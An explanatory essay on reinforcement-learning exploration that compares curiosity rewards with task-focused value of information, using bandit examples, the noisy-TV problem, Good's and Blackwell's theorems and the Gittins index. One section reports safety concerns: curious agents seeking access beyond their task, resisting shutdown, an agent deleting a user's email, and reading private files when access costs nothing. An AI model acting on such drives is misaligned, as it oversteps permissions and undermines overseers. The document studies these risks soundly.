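# Exploration guided by the task value of information, compared with open-ended curiosity

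## Curiosity rewards and the question of when an agent has learned enough

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program does not know at first which actions those are, so it has to explore, which means choosing actions for what it can learn from them and not only for their immediate reward. One way to make it explore is to add a *curiosity reward*, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or learning, whether or not the new knowledge helps with the task. The other is to leave the reward unchanged and build a program that seeks information only as far as it expects the information to increase its reward from the task.

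The two designs differ most over when to stop exploring. A program that explores only for its task should stop once nothing it could still learn would improve its results. Whether a curiosity-driven program ever stops depends on exactly what it is rewarded for.

### Agents, returns and a small bandit

An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a thermostat or a chess program. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen ("turn left at every junction" is a policy for a maze). The *return* is the total reward the agent collects over time, and *task return* is the return on the job its designers gave it. Many formulations multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81 today. A reward of 1 at every step forever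 would add up to infinity without discounting, but with discounting the total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Most researchers in the field model the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and reward that depend only on the current state and action. Snakes and ladders fits this model because the odds of reaching each square next depend on the current square, not on how the player got there. The simplest case is a *bandit*, named after a nickname for slot machines, which has one state and a few actions whose payoffs the agent may not know.

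This two-action bandit is small enough to work through by hand. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the agent knows this. Action 2 is either good, giving a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, or bad, giving a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. Before play starts, the agent assigns probability 0.2 to "good" and 0.8 to "bad". We call this the *known standard* game because the agent can compare action 2 with action 1, whose reward probability it already knows.

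Those opening probabilities are the agent's *prior*. Suppose it tries action 2 and wins. The probability that the action was good and would win was 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15, and the probability that it was bad and would win was 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20, so the probability that it is good is now 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.43. A loss would have lowered it to about 0.08. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*.

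*Regret* is the reward lost by not taking the best action from the start. If action 2 is good, an agent that plays action 1 a hundred times loses 1/4 per play on average, for a regret of 25. *Thompson sampling* is a popular method for keeping regret low. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true, updates on the result and repeats.

*Entropy* is uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and the agent's 0.2/0.8 prior about action 2 has 0.72 because the agent considers one type more likely. The *mutual information* between two unknowns is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. Playing action 2 once lowers the entropy about its type by 0.12 bits on average. A win raises the entropy to 0.99 bits, because it moves the agent's belief towards fifty-fifty, but a loss is more likely and lowers it to 0.39. Playing action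 1 gives 0 bits about anything the agent doesn't know. An action's *information gain* is the expected drop in uncertainty about a stated unknown. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) shows that this equals the mutual information between that unknown and the next observation.

### What curiosity rewards pay for

At each step, the agent usually receives its task reward plus β times a curiosity reward, where β sets the weight of curiosity relative to the task. Methods differ in how they define the curiosity reward.

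The oldest idea is to reward the agent for visiting rare states. A *count bonus* is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state (or tried an action there). The error of an estimate from n samples shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent might still be. In a video game the exact same screen rarely recurs, so the raw count is useless. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used a *pseudo-count* instead. They fit a model that gives each screen a probability, then check how much seeing a screen once more raises its probability. A rise from 10% to 18% corresponds to a count of about 1, and a rise from 10% to 10.1% to a count of about 90.

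Another family of curiosity rewards is based on *prediction error*. The agent trains a model to forecast what it will see next, and its reward is the size of the model's error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. Their better version outscored random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. They suspect this is partly because good game designers place points where players will see something new. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) uses a variant in which the agent learns to copy the output of a fixed, random neural network. The copy is poor on unfamiliar screens, so its error indicates novelty.

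A curiosity reward can measure information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the environment, rather than how surprising the observation is. The pure case is Orseau's Knowledge-Seeking Agent, described in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. This agent has no task and aims only to explore its world entirely.

The three curiosity rewards lead to different behavior in the known standard game. Suppose three agents receive no task reward, and each picks the action with the highest expected curiosity reward on the next play. The agent with the count bonus alternates between the two actions. The agent rewarded for prediction error, measured in bits of surprise, always plays action 1, because a fair coin yields 1 bit of surprise per toss and action 2 always yields slightly less. It therefore never learns whether action 2 is good. The agent rewarded for information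 gain always plays action 2, because action 1 provides no information, and it continues even when it is almost certain that action 2 is worse. However long it plays, its total reward averages at most 0.72 bits, which was its initial uncertainty about action 2.

### The noisy television

Action 1 in that game is a small example of the best-known failure of curiosity rewards. An agent exploring a maze might find a room with a television showing static. Each frame is unpredictable, and watching more of them doesn't help the agent predict the next. If the agent is rewarded for prediction error, it gets more reward there than anywhere else in the maze and has no reason to leave. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991, and the problem with random environments came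 up the same year.

Burda and colleagues tested the television thought experiment in a maze with nine rooms and a single reward of +1, in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only that reward never found the goal in any trial, whereas agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the experimenters added a television and gave the agents an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically. Given long enough, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, so the television did not always stop them from learning the task, at least when they also had a task reward.

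Learning does not stop the agent from being rewarded for watching the static. Even if it knows the exact probability of every frame, its surprise at each frame still averages the entropy of the static. Its expected total reward after N frames is therefore N times that entropy, and this total keeps growing for as long as the agent watches. A deterministic process has the same effect if the agent's model is too weak to learn it or if the process depends on something the agent can't see.

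A count bonus works a little better. If the television cycles through a fixed set of pictures, the bonus for each picture shrinks each time it appears, but the total still grows without limit. If the bonus on the nth visit to a picture is 1/√n, the total after N visits is 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, or about 2√N, which is roughly 200 after 10,000 visits and 2,000 after a million. If the television never repeats a picture, every frame is a first visit and the bonus does not shrink at all.

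A reward for information gain should be immune to the static, because once the agent knows what the screen shows, watching it changes no belief about how the maze works and earns nothing. Bellemare and colleagues prove, for a broad class of models, that the information gain from a state is at most 1 divided by its pseudo-count. If pseudo-counts keep pace with real counts, a reward of that size adds up to roughly log N over N visits, compared with 2√N for the count bonus. But they also cite an earlier result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

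Exact information gain is infeasible to compute for large neural networks, so researchers use approximations, which can wrongly reward an agent for watching static. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the task as separating *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no amount of data will reduce. They report that most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data to do this, and that noise dominates exploration until they can. They instead reward *learning progress*, the fall in the model's prediction error from one update to the next. Static produces no such progress, so it earns no reward. They still call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) opens with the same problem and describes learning progress as a target for which every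 existing measure is a proxy.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) instead attributes the television problem to a mismatch between the bonus an agent receives for an observation and the observation's value. An hour of static may give the agent more information, but that information has no value if it cannot help the agent get a higher return. On this view, the remedy is to judge an observation by its *value of information*, the increase in expected task return from being able to act on it.

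### Why open-ended curiosity worries safety researchers

An agent stuck in front of a television is a nuisance but harmless, whereas a capable agent that keeps exploring could be dangerous. If every new observation earns reward, the agent has a reason to seek access to rooms, sensors, databases and networks that its task doesn't require. It also has a reason to keep running, because shutdown would end the supply of observations. Hazards deter it from exploring only to the extent that they reduce its future curiosity rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that self-preservation is useful for achieving almost any other goal. Open-ended curiosity is an awkward special case because the goal is never complete, so staying on never stops being useful.

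Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-driven agents on games and removed every signal that a game was over, so that death was "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents still avoided dying, even though they had no explicit reward for surviving. Death sent them back to the opening screen, which they could already predict well, so they earned no curiosity reward there.

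*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tests agents in a grid world with patches of ice, where the agent slips at random, and lava, which kills it. Over runs of 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most. It also died often, because it kept returning to the ice to try to predict its own slips, and slid into the lava. The measure of information gain therefore partly rewarded noise. An agent rewarded for control over its next state stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards together gave more discoveries per death than information gain alone.

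*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves the most general result, which concerns agents guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent can never permanently rule out an untried course of action, because it might lead to something better. If the environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left permanently unable to reach that outcome, hence "killed or incapacitated" in the title. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, which amounts to assuming that it can recover from every mistake. The theorem applies even without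 a curiosity reward, because the danger comes from the guarantee of exploring enough, however designers achieve it.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, worry more about prediction. Overseers can partly predict a system that optimises a fixed reward, because it is more likely to behave in ways that score well. They lose that basis for prediction when a system keeps producing novelty, and a safety check it passes today covers less and less of what it does later. This argument seems sound as far as it goes, but the incidents the paper cites are less relevant. In one of them, an agent deleted a user's email after losing an instruction to ask first, which is a failure of memory and has little to do with curiosity.

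In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. Across 13 frontier models, they found it generally lower than the other motives they tested. For now, open-ended curiosity seems to be more a risk of how designers might build agents than a tendency of the agents already in use.

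### Satiable and insatiable drives

Here, a drive for information is *satiable* if, for any fixed sacrifice, a finite amount of learning leaves the agent unwilling to make that sacrifice to learn more. Human curiosity can instead grow as it is satisfied. The neuroscientists Daphna Shohamy and Yaniv Abir report that, in a study of 5,831 volunteers, a satisfying answer raised people's curiosity about related questions (Zuckerman Institute, *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less*, 2026).

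Prediction error fails the test wherever there is static, because the thousandth frame is worth as much as the first. The result for the count bonus is less clear. If β is 1, each visit carries a penalty of 0.01, and the set of states is fixed, the agent gives up on a state after 10,000 visits. But suppose the agent could then get a million more visits for a single penalty up front. Without discounting, those visits would be worth about 1,810 to it, and the total would grow without limit as more visits were added, even though the bonus for each one shrinks toward zero. Discounting limits the total, because the whole future stream is then worth at most 1/(1 − γ) times the next bonus.

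Information gain meets both criteria in the standard two-action game, where the agent can never earn more than its remaining uncertainty. This result depends partly on the choice of game. Sun and colleagues analyze a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The total gain from T tosses grows without limit, but only like log T, so going from a thousand tosses to a million adds only about 5 bits. They also describe an endless row of slot machines in which machine n has n possible outcomes, so the first pull of each new machine yields more information than the first pull of the one before. An information-seeking agent would always have more to gain there by trying a new machine. Whether the drive for information can be satisfied therefore depends on how much there is to learn in the environment, and the real world is probably closer to the row of machines than to the two-action game.

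An agent that values information only for its task appears to avoid this dependence. Even if the row of machines is endless, most of what the agent could learn from it would not change how it does its task, so that information has no value to it. If this holds generally, the design itself limits the agent's curiosity, and nobody has to tune that limit or keep televisions out of the agent's environment. It is less clear that this holds for a task that runs for decades, or for one so broad that almost any fact might bear on it. An agent that stops exploring when exploring no longer seems worthwhile will also sometimes stop too early, before trying the better action.

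## What a piece of information is worth to a decision

A traveler who will carry an umbrella regardless of the forecast has no reason to pay for the forecast. The value of information formalizes this idea. If that value has an upper limit, so does the amount of exploring an agent will do.

### Sample information and perfect information

Let θ be what the agent doesn't know, such as whether action 2 is good or bad, and let U(a, θ) be the average reward from action a when the truth is θ. An agent that has to choose now averages each action's reward over the possible values of θ, weighted by its prior, and takes the action with the highest average. Its expected reward is maxₐ E[U(a, θ)], where E is the weighted average and maxₐ is the highest value across actions.

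Now suppose the agent can make an observation x before it chooses. It updates its probabilities and takes whichever action is best given x. The *value of sample information* (VSI) is the expected improvement:

VSI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | x] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

The *value of perfect information* (VPI) is the improvement from an observation that reveals θ itself:

VPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

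Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) made the first quantity a standard tool of statistics. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the usual reference for the second.

In the known standard game, an uninformed agent plays action 1 and expects 0.5 per round, because action 2 yields 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35 on average. An agent that knew whether action 2 was good would play it when it was and play action 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.05 per round.

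To calculate the value of sample information, suppose the agent can watch demonstrations of action 2 before it commits to one action for all later rounds. It should choose action 2 only if it thinks "good" is more likely than "bad". Those odds start at 1 to 4. Each win multiplies them by 3 and each loss divides them by 3, so the agent switches only when wins lead losses by at least two. A single demonstration can't produce that lead, so it is worth nothing, even though it gives the agent 0.12 bits of information about action 2. Two demonstrations are both wins with probability 0.1625. The agent then expects about 0.596 from action 2, 0.096 more than from action 1, so the pair is worth 0.1625 × 0.096, or about 0.016 per round.

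| Demonstrations watched | Value per later round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.049 |
| Perfect information | 0.050 |

Two demonstrations can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone, so their values can't simply be added. A rule that considers only the value of the next demonstration would never request the first.

### Good's theorem on free information

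Every value in the table is zero or more, and the same holds beyond this game. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected reward never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook.

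The proof is short. Let a* be the action the agent would choose without looking.

1. After any observation x, the agent picks the action that is best given x. By its updated probabilities, this is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available.
2. Average both sides over everything the agent might observe. On the left is the expected reward of looking first.
3. On the right is the average, over all observations, of what a* is worth after each one. That average is simply what a* is worth now.

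So looking first is at least as good as deciding now. The two are equal only if the same action is best after every possible observation. The agent would then have taken that action without looking, so the observation is worth nothing.

Good's result concerns expectations, so an agent can still be unlucky and see something misleading. The result also depends on assumptions that can fail, such as that getting information doesn't change the rewards. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader would enjoy the novel more, but not after learning who committed the crime, and so does better to choose without seeing a plot summary.

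In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, whose contents depend on what a reliable predictor expected. If the predictor expected the agent to look out of the window before choosing, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box instead, which is worth only $0.50 by the agent's beliefs before looking. This calculation uses causal decision theory, on which looking can't change what is already in the boxes. Looking does harm here because the act itself is evidence about the boxes, whatever the weather turns out to be.

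Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof requires the agent to be *certain* that it will revise its probabilities correctly, and this is the assumption most likely to matter for a learning program. The proof doesn't cover an agent that will revise them correctly but isn't certain of it. Suppose the agent in the known standard game expects to overreact to a single win and switch to action 2. After one win, action 2 is worth only 0.464 per round, so the switch would be a mistake. The agent would then value one free demonstration at −0.0125 per round, and it would give up a little reward to avoid seeing it. Neth thinks that even a perfectly rational agent should allow for such errors, since how it will update is a fact about the world like any other. Programs with large models usually update only approximately, so such errors are a realistic possibility for them.

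The theorem can also fail for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probability rather than single numbers. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows this for the plausible existing rules for deciding with such beliefs. Some theorists object to those rules because they think no sensible agent would pay to stay ignorant. Neth replies that ordinary expected-reward agents sometimes should pay, so the objection needs qualifying. The theorem also covers only an agent's own decisions. Neth notes that Good later found that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing.

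### When one source of information is better for every task

The value of an observation depends on the decision, but some sources of information are better than others for every decision. The statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this is true. In his terms, an *experiment* is a set of possible signals and the probability of each signal in each state of the world. A demonstration of action 2 is an experiment with two signals, where a win has probability 0.75 if the action is good and 0.25 if it is bad.

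*Garbling* an experiment means randomly scrambling its signals without looking at the true state. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example with three signals, here called high, medium and low. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the second. Suppose a clerk reports every high as a win and every low as a loss, and tosses a fair coin to decide how to report each medium. The clerk then reports a win with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 in the first state and 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 in the second. A demonstration of action 2 has the same probabilities, so it is a garbled copy of the three-signal test.

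In the known standard game, a high signal raises the probability that action 2 is good from 0.2 to 0.6. This is enough to make the agent switch, so the three-signal test is worth 0.01 per round. The clerk garbles the test by reporting both high signals and uninformative medium signals as wins. A reported win raises the probability only to 0.43, so the agent never switches and the report is worth nothing.

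By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every prior and every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbled copy of the first. If it is, an agent with the first experiment can garble the result and then act as it would have acted on the second. If no garbling turns the first experiment into the second, then for some decision problem the second allows a combination of average rewards across the states that the first cannot match. A plane separates that combination from everything the first experiment allows, and the plane's slope gives the weights for a problem in which the second experiment gives a higher average reward.

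Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved both halves for two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, then gave a new proof without that restriction.

Perfect information is at the top of this ordering because anyone who knows the true state can simulate any experiment about it. No experiment is therefore worth more than perfect information. A signal with the same probabilities in every state is at the bottom. Most pairs of experiments in between can't be ranked, and measuring their information in bits doesn't change that.

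An alarm that rings one time in ten when action 2 is good, and never when it is bad, yields about 0.05 bits, less than half as much as a demonstration. But a ring proves that action 2 is good, so the alarm is worth 0.005 per round, while the demonstration is worth nothing. If action 1 paid 0.4 instead of 0.5, a single win would be enough to make the agent switch, and the demonstration would be worth 0.0225 per round against 0.007 for the alarm. An agent rewarded for bits gained would prefer the demonstration in both games.

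### The limit on paid observations

Suppose the agent pays a fee c for each demonstration. Let D be its expected earnings if it decides now, and M its expected earnings if it could decide with perfect information. The value of perfect information is then M − D. Both D and M change as the agent learns.

M is the average, under the agent's current beliefs, of the best reward available in each state. An agent that updates correctly cannot expect M to rise or fall, because its possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average back to its prior. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow that action 2 is good, it should already be more confident today. By Good's theorem, D can only stay the same or rise in expectation. The agent therefore never expects the gap M − D to grow, and the amount by which it expects an observation to shrink the gap equals the value of that observation.

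In the game, one win raises the value of perfect information from 0.05 to 0.107 per round, and one loss lowers it to 0.019. A win has probability 0.35 and a loss 0.65, so the average is still 0.05. This matches the zero value of a single demonstration. Two demonstrations are worth 0.016, and they lower the average by that amount, to 0.034. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) prove the general result in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. If uncertainty is measured by the loss from not knowing the state in a decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected value of the information in that problem.

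All the observations the agent could ever make are therefore worth at most M − D in total. Let N be the number it buys. It could always buy none and earn D. A plan that is at least as good as this must satisfy M − c · E[N] ≥ D, because even perfect information would bring in only M before fees. Rearranging gives

E[N] ≤ (M − D)/c = VPI/c

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves the *satiation bound* for programs that decide how many simulations to run before making a move, as in Go. It also shows that any plan with an infinite expected number of simulations has a value of minus infinity, so an optimal agent stops simulating with probability 1.

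With 100 later rounds, perfect information is worth 100 × 0.05 = 5, so at a fee of 0.1 the agent expects to buy at most 50 demonstrations. The best plan is to stop as soon as losses lead by three or wins lead by six, which takes only about 7 demonstrations on average. Under this plan, the agent expects to spend about 0.7 on fees and gain about 4.8 in reward from better choices.

The same limit applies to information sold in bulk. A million demonstrations for a single price would be worth at most 5 to this agent, whereas the undiscounted count bonus had no such limit.

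The bound applies to the expected number of purchases, not the actual number. If wins and losses keep alternating, the odds keep returning to 1 to 4, and an agent that bought at those odds before will buy again. It can end up spending more than the information was ever worth, because the fees it has already paid don't affect whether the next purchase is worthwhile. Long runs of this kind are exponentially unlikely. Hay and colleagues give a similar example, but they also find a strict maximum for a different prior. If the unknown action's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the known action succeeds with probability λ, the best plan never makes more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 observations. For λ = 1/2 and a fee of c = 0.01, that is 22. With this prior, many wins and equally many losses make the agent confident that the unknown success rate is close to 1/2, the same as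 the known action's, so it hardly matters which action it picks.

### What the bound assumes

The limit applies to what the agent expects under its own prior, and a surprising result can make more information worth buying. The win that raised the value of perfect information to 0.107 per round also raised the limit on further purchases from 50 to 107. The agent can't expect many such increases, because a quantity that is never negative and never rises in expectation has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching ten times its present level. That probability also depends on the agent's prior. If action 2 actually won half the time, which the prior rules out, the plan above would take 18 demonstrations on average instead of 7.

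The decision problem also has to stay the same. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) studies which changes to a problem make information worth more. The condition is that the best achievable reward, plotted against the agent's belief, becomes more convex, meaning that it bends upward more strongly. In the known standard game, this graph is flat at 0.5 until the agent thinks action 2 is more likely good than bad, then climbs to 0.75, and all the value of information comes from that bend.

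New options can raise or lower the value of information. If a third action always gives a reward of 0.75, information about action 2 becomes worthless. If the third action instead gives a reward of 1 when action 2 is bad and nothing when action 2 is good, the value of perfect information triples to 0.15 per round. An agent that had stopped exploring might then have good reason to start again.

The stakes must also be finite. In this game they grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so 1,000 rounds would raise the limit to 500 demonstrations, and an endless game without discounting would have no limit. The derivation also subtracts fees directly from rewards, which makes sense for an agent that maximizes expected return but needs more care for a risk-averse one. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against comparing information from different problems by the increase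 in expected utility when attitudes to risk matter.

Finally, the bound VPI/c limits the agent only if each observation reduces the agent's own return by some amount c. As c approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, and at zero it restricts nothing. When c is zero, an agent that satisfies Good's assumptions never has a reason to refuse information, and it has a positive reason to take any that might change its choice. If reading a user's private files does the user serious harm but doesn't reduce the agent's reward, c is still zero. The value of information alone won't stop the agent from reading them, but the designers can penalize such access in the reward or forbid it outright.

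## Bayes-optimal exploration: planning over what might be learned

So far the agent could watch demonstrations before choosing an action. Most learning agents have to take an action to find out its reward, and they give up reward while they learn. In the known standard game, the agent gives up 0.15 in expected reward the first time it plays action 2, because action 2 yields 0.35 on average and action 1 yields 0.5. An agent with no curiosity reward will still accept this loss if it plans far enough ahead and takes into account that its beliefs will change.

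### Beliefs as part of the state

To plan over learning, the agent treats its posterior as part of the state. If s is the agent's physical situation and b is its posterior, then the pair (s, b) is a *hyperstate*. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the standard name for the larger problem, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, and credits it to Michael Duff's 2002 thesis. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, but it does know its own probabilities and how Bayes' rule will revise them after each observation. The larger problem therefore has no unknown probabilities, and the usual equation for planning, the *Bellman equation*, applies to it:

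V(s, b) = maxₐ { R(s, b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) }

Here R is the expected immediate reward, o is a possible next observation, s′ is the next physical state and b′ is the posterior after observing o. The value of a hyperstate is the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value.

The equation accounts for future learning through b′. If b replaced b′, the agent would plan as though it could never learn, and in a bandit it would always take the action with the highest average reward. With b′, an action with a lower immediate reward can still have a higher value, because it may lead to beliefs that let the agent choose better later. A policy that solves the equation is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's prior.

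The equation includes no reward for novelty or for information itself. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns and ignores distracting parts of the environment. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore not give up any reward to watch television static.

### Two rounds, three rounds, ten rounds

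Suppose the agent has seen one free demonstration of action 2, which was a win. It now thinks action 2 is good with probability 0.43 and expects 0.464 from it. Two rounds remain, without discounting. Playing action 1 twice would give 1 in total. If the agent plays action 2 first, there are two branches:

- It wins with probability 0.464. The probability of "good" rises to 0.69, action 2 is now worth 0.596, and the agent plays it again.
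- It loses with probability 0.536. The probability falls back to 0.2, and the agent plays action 1 for 0.5.

The total is 0.464 + 0.464 × 0.596 + 0.536 × 0.5 = 1.009, so action 2 is the better first move even though it has the lower average. The agent gives up 0.036 in the first round and expects to gain 0.045 in the second.

One round earlier, the agent has the original prior of 0.2 and three rounds to play. If it tries action 2, it wins with probability 0.35 and reaches the position above, which is worth 1.009. After a loss, its best plan is to play action 1 twice, for an expected reward of 1. Trying action 2 first is therefore worth 0.35 + 0.35 × 1.009 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.353, compared with 1.5 for playing action 1 throughout. Three rounds are too few for the agent to use what it learns to make up for the expected reward it gives up by trying action 2.

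Repeating this calculation for longer games shows that nine rounds are still too few to make trying action 2 worthwhile. With ten rounds, trying action 2 first is worth 5.004, compared with 5 for action 1, so the agent tries it and gives up on it if the first play is a loss. The limit from the previous section still holds, because learning during play can't be worth more than knowing the answer at the start. Perfect information would be worth 0.5 over ten rounds, and the agent expects to gain less than a hundredth of that.

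### The Gittins index

With several unknown actions, the tree grows quickly, and for a long time the problem looked hopeless. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell an exchange in which one eminent researcher tells another that the bandit problem "is not of such a nature that it *can* be solved". Gittins and Jones published a solution in 1974. It gives each action a number, the *Gittins index*, that depends only on what the agent knows about that action. The best policy is to always play the action with the highest index.

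The index comes from comparing an uncertain option with a sure one. In Scully and Terenin's main example, an agent pays to open boxes and finally keeps the contents of one open box. One box is already open and holds 10. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5. Each is otherwise empty and costs 1 to open. If the agent could open only one, box 1 would be the better choice, because after the opening cost it improves on 10 by an average of 1, and box 2 by only 0.6. But the agent can open the other box if the first one is empty, so starting with box 2 is worth 11.4 on average, and starting with box 1 is worth 11.3.

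A box's index is the guaranteed prize at which opening it would just break even. For box 1 this is 12, because a one-in-two chance of gaining 2 is worth the fee of 1. For box 2 it is 13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 is also worth 1. The agent should open box 2 because its index is higher.

For an action in a bandit, the sure prize is a fixed reward in every round. The index is the fixed reward at which the agent is indifferent between taking it forever and first trying the action, while free to quit at any time. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give an equivalent formula, in which the index is the highest ratio that any quitting rule achieves of expected discounted reward before quitting to the expected discounted number of rounds played.

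For action 2 in the known standard game with γ = 0.9, the best rule is to quit as soon as losses outnumber wins. Under this rule, a good action lasts 7.23 discounted rounds on average, and a bad one lasts 1.70. The expected discounted reward is 0.2 × 7.23 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1.70 × 0.25 ≈ 1.42, and the expected number of discounted rounds is 0.2 × 7.23 + 0.8 × 1.70 ≈ 2.81. Their ratio is 0.508, barely above the 0.5 from action 1, so the agent starts with action 2.

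The index exceeds the action's mean of 0.35 by 0.158. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, call this excess the *learning bonus*. It resembles a curiosity reward, except that the prior, the discount factor and the task's own rewards determine its size, so nobody has to choose it.

Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for actions whose success rate is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99. Across the rows below, the mean stays at 0.5 and only the amount of evidence changes.

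| Observed so far | Gittins index | Learning bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.870 | 0.370 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.784 | 0.284 |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.695 | 0.195 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.650 | 0.150 |

An action with one success and two failures has a mean of 0.4 but an index of 0.673, so the agent prefers it to the action in the last row. Edwards and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a broad family of reward distributions, the index always falls as evidence accumulates if the mean stays the same.

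With only two hypotheses about action 2, the bonus in the known standard game depends more on the agent's uncertainty than on the number of plays. A first win leaves the agent close to fifty-fifty between the hypotheses and raises the bonus slightly, from 0.158 to 0.166. A first loss lowers it to 0.092. After three straight wins, it falls to 0.048.

Villar and colleagues also simulated a trial of two treatments with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Assigning 148 patients to the treatments at random cured 59.2 of them on average. The Gittins rule cured 70.2, close to the 74 that doctors could expect if they knew the better treatment from the start. But the rule assigned so few patients to the worse treatment that the chance of detecting the difference between the two fell from 81% under random assignment to 36%, much lower than a scientist would want.

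The index is exactly optimal only if the actions are independent, an action doesn't change while the agent isn't playing it, and the game continues forever with discounting. With a fixed last round, the theorem fails because the remaining time shrinks for every action at once. A modified index for this case falls as the end approaches. For an untried treatment, Villar and colleagues give 0.856 with 80 patients left, 0.811 with 40 and 0.5 with one, which includes no bonus for the last patient. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) compares a similar index with the true optimum in a two-action game of up to 70 rounds and describes it as a good approximation.

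### Approximating the plan

By Villar and colleagues' formula, planning for three unknown treatments over 100 rounds takes about 1.1 billion calculations when working backward through the joint beliefs, and 4,851 with the Gittins index. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, shows that the index is practical to compute for common reward distributions. The index doesn't apply in a maze, because each step changes where the agent is as well as what it knows. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, a full belief tree splits 12 ways at every step and has about 62 billion branches after ten steps.

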